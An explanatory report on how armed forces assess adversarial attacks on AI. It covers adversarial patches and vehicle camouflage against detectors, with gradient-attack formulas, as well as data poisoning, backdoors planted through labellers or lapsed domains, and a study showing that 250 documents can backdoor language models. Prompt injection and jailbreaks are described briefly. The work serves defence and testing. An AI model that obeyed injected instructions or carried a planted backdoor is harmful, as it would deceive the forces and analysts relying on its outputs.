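# How armed forces and security agencies assess and counter adversarial attacks on AI, and what falls to developers

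## What adversarial attacks on AI are, and who in defence deals with them

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate manipulation of its inputs, its training data, its instructions or the model itself to make the system fail or reveal something. An attacker might paint a pattern on a vehicle so that a drone's software mislabels it, or plant a false report among the files that an analyst's chatbot consults. Neither attack requires breaking into a computer. Research on such attacks dates back to at least 1988. In 2004 researchers showed that altered messages could fool the learned models in spam filters, and the field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that learned models get wrong.

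*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as AI 100-2e2025. It is voluntary guidance and covers all kinds of AI, both civilian and military.

Adversarial attacks are a particular concern for armed forces because opponents in war have the time and motive to prepare them. Forces therefore can't count on attacks staying rare, as one might hope in everyday life. They also most want to send machines into contested areas, where the opponent has the most control over what the sensors pick up. Alhajjar points out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper on the threat to NATO missions, that the designers of machine-learning techniques did not have intelligent opponents in mind.

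### How a model learns, and why that leaves it open

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Suppose a developer (the company or body that trains the model) wants software that tells tanks from lorries in aerial photographs. People label thousands of photographs. A training program then runs them through the model, measures how far its answers differ from the labels, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer stops training, tests the model on labelled photographs held back from training, and uses it on new, unlabelled images. Anyone who has the final weights can run and study the model.

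Training gives an image-recognition model a boundary in a space of pixel values, with "tank" on one side and "lorry" on the other. The boundary may rest on statistical regularities that no person would use or notice, which is one explanation Vassilev and colleagues give for why tiny changes can move an image across it. Given a model *f*, a photograph *x* of a tank and a target label *t*, such as "lorry", the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. This is a routine calculation for an attacker who has the model's weights. It uses the same mathematics as training, but adjusts the image to produce a wrong answer instead of adjusting the weights to produce the right one. The attack leaves the software unchanged, so a virus scan would find nothing.

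Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next fragment of text in enormous collections, much of it scraped from the internet. Developers then fine-tune them on human-written answers and human ratings so that they follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These models have a further weakness because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. The application's standing instructions, the user's question and any document the model fetches all reach it as text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets a database run commands typed into a web form.

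Cryptographers can prove some ciphers secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proof exists for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Defences also have a poor record, and one research team got round 13 published ones. Robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, therefore needs repeated measurement.

### The classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They describe evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models. Generative models are vulnerable to many of the same attacks and to some that are specific to generative AI.

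**Evasion** happens after a model is deployed. The attacker alters the model's input so that it misclassifies or misses an object, without changing the model itself. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. A printed or painted pattern made for this purpose is called an adversarial patch.

**Poisoning** happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker puts corrupted material in the training data. (The term here also covers corrupting data that a finished model consults, which Vassilev and colleagues class separately.) Crude poisoning makes the whole model less accurate, and ordinary accuracy checks usually catch it. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, is harder to find. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face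 recognition. The attacker usually needs to reach the system twice, first to corrupt the training data and later to show the trigger to the deployed model. An attacker who supplies the model, or tampers with its weights on the way to the customer, does not need to corrupt the training data.

**Privacy attacks** also come after deployment. With enough well-chosen queries, an attacker can find out whether a given record was in the training data, or recover some of its content. For a model trained on classified imagery, that could expose what a force has photographed. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or learning confidential details about it, by querying it many times. According to one published result, an exact copy is out of reach, but an attacker can still practise an evasion attack on a model that performs about as well.

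**Misuse** is the goal that Vassilev and colleagues add for generative AI. The attacker, often the model's user, words a request to get round the developer's restrictions, which is known as a jailbreak. Prompt injection is a different technique, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. It can serve almost any purpose. For example, a web page with hidden instructions can make an assistant leak a document, falsify a summary or stop working.

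### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Apart from misuse, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property the attack damages. An attack on availability makes the system useless or slow. Early attacks on spam filters did this by causing so many false alarms that nobody could rely on the filter, and attackers could do the same to a target-recognition system. An attack on integrity makes the system give the answer the attacker wants, such as "lorry". An attack on privacy extracts information about the model, its training data or the documents it can access.

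How much the attacker knows about the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights. Few real opponents will know this much, but testers assume they do in order to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Recent black-box methods for evading classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

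An opponent can seldom send a thousand test images to a classifier on a closed military network, but may not need to, because attacks transfer between models. An input made to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task, so an attacker can build a substitute, work out a white-box attack on it and try the result on the real target. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

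The documented attacks outside the laboratory are civilian and mostly crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, in which people wore masks or showed deepfakes or pictures of others. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. Published military examples tend to be hypothetical. In The Forge, an Australian defence journal, Shaza Arif described in December 2025 how an opponent might poison a sonar classifier so that it confuses friendly and hostile ships, but she cited no recorded case. The lack of published military cases is weak evidence either way, since neither attackers nor defenders have much reason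 to publish a success.

### Hacking, accidents and an opponent's own AI

Ordinary hacking exploits software faults, stolen passwords or careless users to gain unauthorised access. An adversarial attack exploits behaviour the model has learned, and may need no more access than a place in a camera's field of view. Attackers often combine the two. For example, a thief who hacks a server and copies a model's weights can then mount white-box attacks on the model. Engineers can patch a software fault, but hardening a model against evasion usually means retraining it on adversarial examples, which tends to reduce its accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

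Adversarial attacks are distinct from accidental failures. A model trained on desert imagery may miss vehicles in snow with no enemy involved, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy. The two can look identical to an operator, but an attacker plans the failure for the vehicle and time that matter most. A model that is right 95 times in 100 on average may be wrong every time on the one object that an opponent has prepared.

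Finally, an opponent may use its own AI, for example to steer drones or forge video. Measures that deceive, degrade or disable that AI are called counter-AI. Jailbreaking a commercial chatbot to get help with an operation falls into both categories, because the opponent is attacking the developer's restrictions and using AI against someone else.

### The AI that forces now use

As of February 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) had reported 378 AI use cases. Officials gave that figure to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, which published it in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The count is a poor guide to exposure to attack, because a use case is any specific scenario in which the department uses AI, and a single one can be very large.

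Target recognition is the longest-established kind. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Evasion is the obvious threat to such systems.

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is the best-known decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends assessments or actions to a commander or analyst. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports. Defence officials claim that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's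 figure of more than 100,000 users. The Pentagon's AI chief said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Each tool that moves into a shared platform leaves fewer places to check the platform's answers. Arif recommends independent channels of information, so that an attack on one does not disable the whole.

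General assistants are chatbots for staff work. The Pentagon's central portal for them is GenAI.mil, which offers Google's Gemini alongside tools from OpenAI and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Staff use these assistants to summarise and draft from documents that other people wrote, and those documents can contain prompt injections.

A cyber agent is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result before choosing the next. GAO found agentic AI among the use cases it examined. An agent defending a network might read server logs and then run commands to isolate a suspect machine. An intruder can write to those logs, so the agent would be reading the intruder's text.

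### Who can see and change what

No one person sees a whole attack. The table shows how roles are usually divided, although in a small unit one officer may fill several of them.

| Role | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Recommendations and the wider operation | Which decisions may rest on the system |
| Operator | Single outputs, sometimes beside the raw sensor picture | Whether to accept an output or check it by other means |
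| Intelligence analyst | The sources behind an assessment, and the opponent's habits of deception | Which sources to trust and whether the assessment stands |
| Cyber defender | Network traffic, logins, records of queries | Access, monitoring, isolation of a system |
| Programme manager | Requirements, contract, budget | What the supplier must deliver, test and disclose |
| Tester | Behaviour under trial conditions | The evidence for or against fielding |
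| Integrator | The assembled system, with its data feeds and permissions | Filters, connections, standing instructions |
| Developer | Training data, training process, weights | The model itself |

The integrator is the contractor or military unit that builds a model into a working system. Palantir is the main software integrator for Maven. According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays a DefenseScoop report, a Marine Corps message describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to the department. Government ownership therefore does not mean that the military operates the system. The military has even less control when a company offers its model only as a hosted service. The company keeps the weights, the customer can do little more than query the model, and any further access depends on terms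 such as those in the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies.

In the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on the responsible use of AI, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO found that oversight of this work was understaffed. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that warfighters will be responsible for deciding when to deploy AI-enabled systems and need to understand the systems' limits (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

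When software labels a tank as a lorry, the operator may notice that the label does not fit the picture, and the analyst may know that the opponent has begun painting its vehicles oddly. The cyber defender correctly finds no intrusion, but this could wrongly persuade everyone that nothing hostile has happened. Only the developer, or a tester with the same access, can establish whether the paint pattern exploits the model, and they need the original image and the exact version of the model that processed it. They cannot find out if the integrator built the system to keep the label and discard the image.

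## Fooling systems that recognise targets and objects

Evasion attacks target two main kinds of recognition software. A classifier gives a whole image one label. A detector searches a wide scene, such as a frame of drone video, draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. An attacker can hide a vehicle from a detector by pushing its score below that threshold, without making the model mistake it for something else.

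### How tiny changes add up

Take the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "tank" if the total is above zero and "lorry" if it is below. Zero is the decision boundary. For an image with *n* pixels, the score is

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount *e*. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by the full *e*. No change cancels another, so the score falls by

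*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Say the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The absolute weights then sum to 100. A photograph of a tank scores 0.6. If *e* is 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, the score falls by 1 to −0.4, so the answer becomes "lorry". Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of its changes cancel out. As images get larger, the limit on each change stays the same, but the number of changes that add up grows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets out this argument.

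A neural network stacks many such sums with non-linear steps between them, so no single list of weights tells the attacker which way to push each pixel. The attacker works instead with the loss *L*, the measure of error that the developer reduces during training. For an image *x* with the true label *y*, the problem is to

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*

Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the error. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by *e* in the direction that raises it:

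*δ* = *e* × sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. To fool a detector, the attacker lowers the confidence score of the bounding box instead of raising the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% of the altered images wrong. A neural network got 89.4% of altered digits wrong, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. An operator therefore can't rely on a low confidence score as a warning. A change no bigger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed another network's answer on a colour photograph.

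*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method of attack, concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. In its experiments, networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The method works whether or not the linear explanation is right, but the disagreement leaves developers without an agreed cause to design against.

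### Why an attack can carry over to another model

Practising on a substitute model can work because two models that learned the same task from similar examples tend to respond to similar features.

Attacks designed on one model vary widely in how well they work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same digits, one of them hardened against attack. The ordinary network got 89.4% of images wrong when the changes were designed on it, and 40.9% when they were designed on the hardened network. In a review of earlier work in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) noted that patterns made for YOLOv2, a widely used open detector, carried over poorly to its successor, YOLOv3. However, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports digital vehicle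 camouflage that cut a standard detection score by at least 47.1% across different designs of detector.

An attacker who doesn't know the opponent's exact model can still gain a lot by guessing its general design. A military model trained on imagery the attacker has never seen should be harder to imitate, but experiments on public models and data can't show how much harder.

### From a digital image to a painted vehicle

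An attacker who paints a pattern on a vehicle has less control over what the model receives than one who can edit every pixel of a stored image, because several things between the paint and the model can weaken the pattern.

Distance limits how much of a decal's detail a camera can capture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed decals on vehicles seen from almost directly overhead. In their worked example, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels across, and the sensor averages away any detail smaller than a pixel. A decal must also fit on one flat panel, so a pattern that spans a lorry's cab, the gap behind it and its cargo bed can be made only on a computer.

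Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues limited a pattern to colours measured from a real printer. This weakened the attack against some models but strengthened it against three of six that sort every pixel into fixed classes.

Viewing angle, light, weather and motion change from one frame to the next, so attackers normally optimise the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, with random changes of size, rotation and brightness. The resulting pattern works in more views but is less effective in any one of them, and the simulation may still not match the real scene. *VFACamou* (2026), which is about hiding people, describes drone reconnaissance as especially difficult because the viewing geometry changes continuously and the light can be extreme.

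Whether an attack works also depends on the type of sensor. A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern that exists only in colour may not appear in its image.

### What physical tests have found

In 2017 researchers showed that a small printed pattern, which they called an adversarial patch, could dominate a classifier's answer whatever else was in the picture. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to hiding aircraft. The Dutch research institute TNO, working with the Dutch defence ministry and several universities, digitally pasted patterns onto aircraft in satellite and aerial images. The team measured the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, and set its score on the unaltered images at 100%. A patch one-tenth as wide and one-tenth as high as the box around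 the aircraft cut the score to 37.8%. Random noise of the same size cut it only to 94.0%, so the pattern itself caused most of the drop. Doubling the patch's width and height cut the score to 5.6%, but random noise of that size also cut it to 52.3%. The team did not print a patch or photograph one on an aircraft.

Du and colleagues, at two universities in Adelaide, printed patterns and put them on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from a building at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Depending on the car, the light and the placement, the detector's confidence fell to between 0.197 and 0.748 of its normal level. At the weakest effect, a car that normally scored 0.9 would still score 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5 that the team used elsewhere in the study. They did not film a random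 pattern for comparison, so their field results do not separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the roof.

Covering part of a vehicle can greatly reduce detection even when the pattern is random. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new digital trials with the same kind of detector. An adversarial roof patch lowered average precision from 56.22% to 5.98%, while a random pattern in the same place lowered it to 20.01%. The paper's physical figures repeat those of Du and colleagues row for row, so they are not a second field test. The choice of measure can also change which patterns rank as more effective. Patterns optimised with simulated weather lowered the detector's confidence less than patterns optimised without it, but lowered its average precision more.

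In digital trials, strips laid around a car reduced the detector's confidence more than a patch on its roof, but the roof patch did better in the 2021 field test. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact alignment with the car, and that small placement errors or changes in viewpoint disturb this alignment, while a roof patch moves with the vehicle.

One of the newest aerial studies, by Shrestha and colleagues, also gives the most reason to doubt that these attacks work. In simulation, no pattern raised a detector's failure rate by more than 0.026 over a control of the same size. The patterns did better against some of the models that classify individual pixels, with a net effect of up to 0.120. Physical tests with printed decals showed no sign that the attack carried over. But the tests were too small to refute the simulation, which had predicted a success rate of 0.121, because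 they could not rule out a rate as high as 0.133. Earlier printed trials by Hartnett and colleagues, which Shrestha and colleagues cite, also suggested that overhead attacks are much harder than previous work had implied.

Covering the whole vehicle gives the attacker far more surface to use. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, wrapped a full-size Audi in printed camouflage and photographed it at street level with six cameras arranged as on a self-driving car. They took 150 samples of the car in normal paint, 150 in an earlier camouflage and 150 in their own. They counted an attack as successful when a model that had detected the normally painted car missed the camouflaged one. The success rate was 49.6% against the model they had used to design the pattern and between 42% and 64% against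 three others. For the earlier camouflage, it was between 29% and 43%. In simulation, a patch covering only part of the car had almost no effect on the same type of model.

The attack transfers at a high rate because all four models combine their camera views into a map of the surroundings seen from above, and Lyu and colleagues targeted that shared step. They assume that the attacker knows the target works this way, which limits the attack. They also say that each pattern is tied to the shape of one vehicle, so a different class of vehicle needs a new pattern. But *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that camouflage designed for an off-road car remained effective on a sports car and a minibus. Its physical trials used a 1:18 scale model, with success rates from 65.71% to 72.76% against three families of models.

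Other physical tests are more limited. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone in a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper on the chest. The detector found the person reliably when the sheet was blank and failed completely when it carried an adversarial pattern. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), researchers often run physical tests unsystematically and without a fair comparison. The paper proposes a laboratory protocol with controlled light and with blank and random patterns as baselines.

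The evidence is thus stronger for a fully covered car seen at street level than for a patch seen from the air, which is closer to drone surveillance. None of these tests used a military recognition system. *AutoDetect* (2025), which proposes a way to find poisoned images in military training data, notes that the field still needs large military datasets with physical patches in operational settings.

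### Patterns compared with nets, decoys and jamming

Armed forces already have ways to hide from sensors or mislead them. An adversarial pattern competes with these for money and crew time.

| Measure | What it works against | What the user must know | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | One model, or a family of similar models | The model or a good substitute, and the type of sensor | Specialist staff, trials, a new design when the opponent retrains |
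| Camouflage net or paint | People and recognition software alike | The background and the sensors in use | Material, and time to set up at each halt |
| Decoy | People and software that look for a particular target | How the real target appears to the opponent's sensors | Building, moving and replacing each decoy |
| Jamming | Radio links, satellite navigation or radar | The frequencies and equipment in use | Transmitters, power, and the risk of revealing one's position |

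Nets work badly for some of the most valuable targets. Adhikari and colleagues note that aircraft and ships are difficult to cover and that a large object under a net may keep a recognisable outline. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, call traditional camouflage impractical for aircraft and other large mobile assets. An adversarial patch, by contrast, needs to cover only a small part of the object. Jamming can cut the video link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that runs its recognition model on board can pick out a vehicle without that link.

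These attacks need little computing. Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one consumer graphics card for each patch, and Lyu and colleagues about 20 hours on one data-centre card. Field trials are harder to carry out. Du and colleagues could not test every combination of light and motion, partly because they needed civil aviation approval and available staff.

A pattern also has drawbacks that a net lacks. It doesn't fool a person who looks at the picture, and bright colours may even draw attention. When Adhikari and colleagues muted the colours of their patch, it lost much of its effect. A force can also seldom find out whether its pattern still works, because it doesn't see the output of the opponent's model. If the opponent retrains or replaces the model, the pattern may stop working without the force noticing. A commander could reasonably add a pattern to a net, but relying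 on the pattern alone would be a serious risk.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. At each step of training, the developer computes an attack on the current version of the model and trains it to give the right answer for the altered image. In their digit experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Ordinary accuracy also improved slightly, although hardening usually reduces it. When the hardened network did fail, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same strength barely helped, with error rates under attack of 86.2% and 90.4%, so routine variation in the training images is no substitute for real attacks. Adversarial training takes more computing time because every training step includes an attack, and strong attacks take many steps of their own.

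Lyu and colleagues retrained their models in simulation on 500 images of their camouflage. One detector's average precision on the camouflaged car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost matching its 0.618 on a car in normal paint. Another's rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, against 0.721 for normal paint. They tested the retrained models only on the same camouflage, though a capable opponent would next design a new one to beat them. A third model scored higher after retraining than it had on the normally painted car, so some of the gain probably came from extra training on simulated scenes.

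Certified robustness replaces the trial with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. The linear classifier above gives the photograph a score of 0.6, and its absolute weights sum to 100, so no change smaller than 0.006 per pixel can bring the score down to zero. For deep networks, one method computes worst-case bounds through every layer, but these become looser and slower to compute as networks grow. Another classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes the most common answer. This multiplies the processing for each frame, and the noise hides detail that the model needs for accuracy. A guarantee against faint changes across the whole image doesn't cover a painted roof, which changes some pixels a great deal. Researchers have proved separate guarantees for patches, but the early ones that Adhikari and colleagues reviewed in 2020 applied to classifiers, and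 detectors are harder to certify.

Filters try to find a patch in the image and erase it before the model runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several on 540 phone images of 30 printed patches, taken from 3 to 9 metres away in varied light. Filters that did well against digital patches generally did well against printed ones. One exception, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches, which caused new errors. That would be dangerous in a system that has to detect civilians. Results at 9 metres are also weak evidence of how well a filter would work on images from a drone at 60 metres.

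A large part of the difficulty is finding out whether a defence works. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences addressed only specific, pre-defined attacks (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *GARD* adds that new attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target and were increasingly resistant to countermeasures. DARPA (2021) described a testbed called Armory, in which researchers run defences against known attacks and vary the scenario to see whether the results hold, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that Armory draws on. The library began outside the programme, but GARD helped to develop it.

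The Pentagon planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and pass its products to other offices. An official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools and that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against noise and physical attacks, though the claim about the defences is DARPA's assessment of its own work. The tools make tests easier to repeat, but withstanding known attacks is only a minimum standard. DARPA's later SABER programme uses teams that attack battlefield AI as an opponent would.

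Combining sensors makes the attacker's task harder. A pattern that hides a tank in the colour image may still leave a tank-shaped source of heat in the thermal one. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) agree in *MEC-Patch* that attacks on a single sensor struggle against such cross-checks, but they designed a pattern for both sensors that fooled detectors combining visible and infrared images. They tested it only in simulation, so the result shows that a second sensor doesn't guarantee protection, but not how easily an opponent could exploit this in the field. The second sensor also adds weight, cost and processing, and the integrator must decide what the system does when the two disagree. If the system reports an object only when both sensors find it, an attacker can hide the object by fooling just one. Reporting an object when either sensor finds it avoids this but produces more false alarms.

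Adhikari and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which software searches the footage and an operator confirms or rejects what it finds. This human check can catch false alarms, but the operator is never shown an object that the software misses, and these patterns are meant to hide objects.

Lowering the threshold would send more objects to the operator, but in one example the detector scored the patched jets mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, with a single peak of 0.14, against a threshold of 0.4. A threshold low enough to recover them would flood the operator with false alarms. Analysts can instead check a random sample of the frames the software marked as empty. If they check one frame in a hundred and a hidden vehicle appears in 50 frames, they have about a 40% chance of drawing at least one of those frames. Checking more frames improves the odds but uses up the time the software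 was supposed to save.

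## Corrupting the data and components from which military AI is built

An attacker who can reach a model's training data or components can change the model itself, perhaps years before a soldier uses it, whereas an evasion attack leaves the model unchanged. Few armed forces build a model entirely from their own data and components, so an attacker has several places to interfere.

### Who could insert material, and who could notice

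A typical military model starts with data from the web or a commercial supplier. A developer trains a general model on this data, and an integrator fine-tunes it on military imagery or documents. Once the system is in service, its users collect new data for retraining. A language model may also look up documents each time it answers a question.

| Stage | Who could insert corrupted material | Who could notice |
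|---|---|---|
| Public or commercial data | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page, or a data supplier's staff | The curator of the collection, or the developer before training |
| Pre-trained model | The developer's staff, an intruder on its systems, or someone who uploads an altered copy | The developer, an integrator who compares the file with a signed original, or a tester who scans the weights |
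| Fine-tuning on military data | Labelling contractors and other insiders | A second labeller who checks a sample |
| Retraining in service | The opponent in front of the sensors, or someone using an operator's account | Analysts who know the opponent's habits, or testers who compare the new version with the old one |
| Documents consulted at run time | Anyone who can publish where the system searches | The analyst who opens the source |

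Public data is the cheapest to corrupt. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), buying enough domains to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and for one collection as little as $60. The US National Security Agency issued this guidance with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It also describes an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before a snapshot can get false text into the snapshot before other editors react. By one estimate, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

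A force that buys or downloads a pre-trained model also acquires any flaws the model's developer missed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments in which a backdoor in an image classifier survived retraining for a new task. Fine-tuning on clean military images may therefore leave a backdoor in place. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also warns that evasion attacks are more likely to transfer to a model whose parent model is publicly known.

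A dishonest labeller can plant a backdoor without altering any images. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by an ordinary feature, such as a red car, which an attacker creates by mislabelling the training images that contain it. A labeller on a military project could mark every vehicle with a certain roof rack as civilian. A second labeller checking a sample of the images would catch this only if the sample included enough of those vehicles.

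Retraining a model in service gives an opponent a way to corrupt it without an insider, because the opponent decides what drives past the sensors. It could move altered vehicles through an area for weeks in the hope that the footage becomes training data. NSA and its partners advise developers to verify and validate a model each time new data or user feedback goes into it. A unit that retrains every week may struggle to do this each time.

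### Why a backdoored model can pass its acceptance tests

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything. ExecutiveGov cites a finding that poisoning 3% of the training data cut accuracy by 11%. A buyer who tests the model on reliable images kept out of training would see a loss of that size. The test fails if those images come from the same corrupted source, because answers that repeat the wrong labels are then scored as correct.

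To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add pictures of tanks with a small painted mark to the training data and label them "lorry". The model learns to recognise tanks by their shape and also that the mark means "lorry". Ordinary pictures don't contain the mark, so the two rules seldom conflict and training preserves both.

Suppose the buyer then tests the model on 10,000 photographs. A clean model and a backdoored one might each get 9,500 right. If one photograph happened to contain the mark that triggers the backdoor, the result would be one more error among about 500 others, and the buyer would have no reason to investigate it. Testing on ten times as many photographs of the same kind would not help much, because the buyer needs photographs that contain the mark, and only the attacker knows what it is.

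Inspecting the training data may not reveal the attack. Reese and colleagues describe poisoned images that carry correct labels and show no visible sign of the trigger. Researchers have also hidden backdoors in a model's architecture, the code that determines how its layers process an input. Checking the training data would not detect these backdoors.

### The 250-document study

Earlier work on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, so larger models would be safer because they train on more text. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require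 a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set of training text and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

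Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The trigger was the computer command "sudo", according to ExecutiveGov. The model was meant to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after the first stage of training.

The researchers measured the attack's effect by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without it. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase above 50 meant a noticeable breakdown. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

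The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, and the smallest on 600 million × 20 = 12 billion. The poisoned shares were therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% for the largest model

420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035% for the smallest

The attack still worked when the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have needed 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

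Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when it met a trigger. Similar but incorrect triggers seldom worked, so a tester who guesses a nearly correct trigger may still miss the backdoor. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. They also fine-tuned the openly available Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

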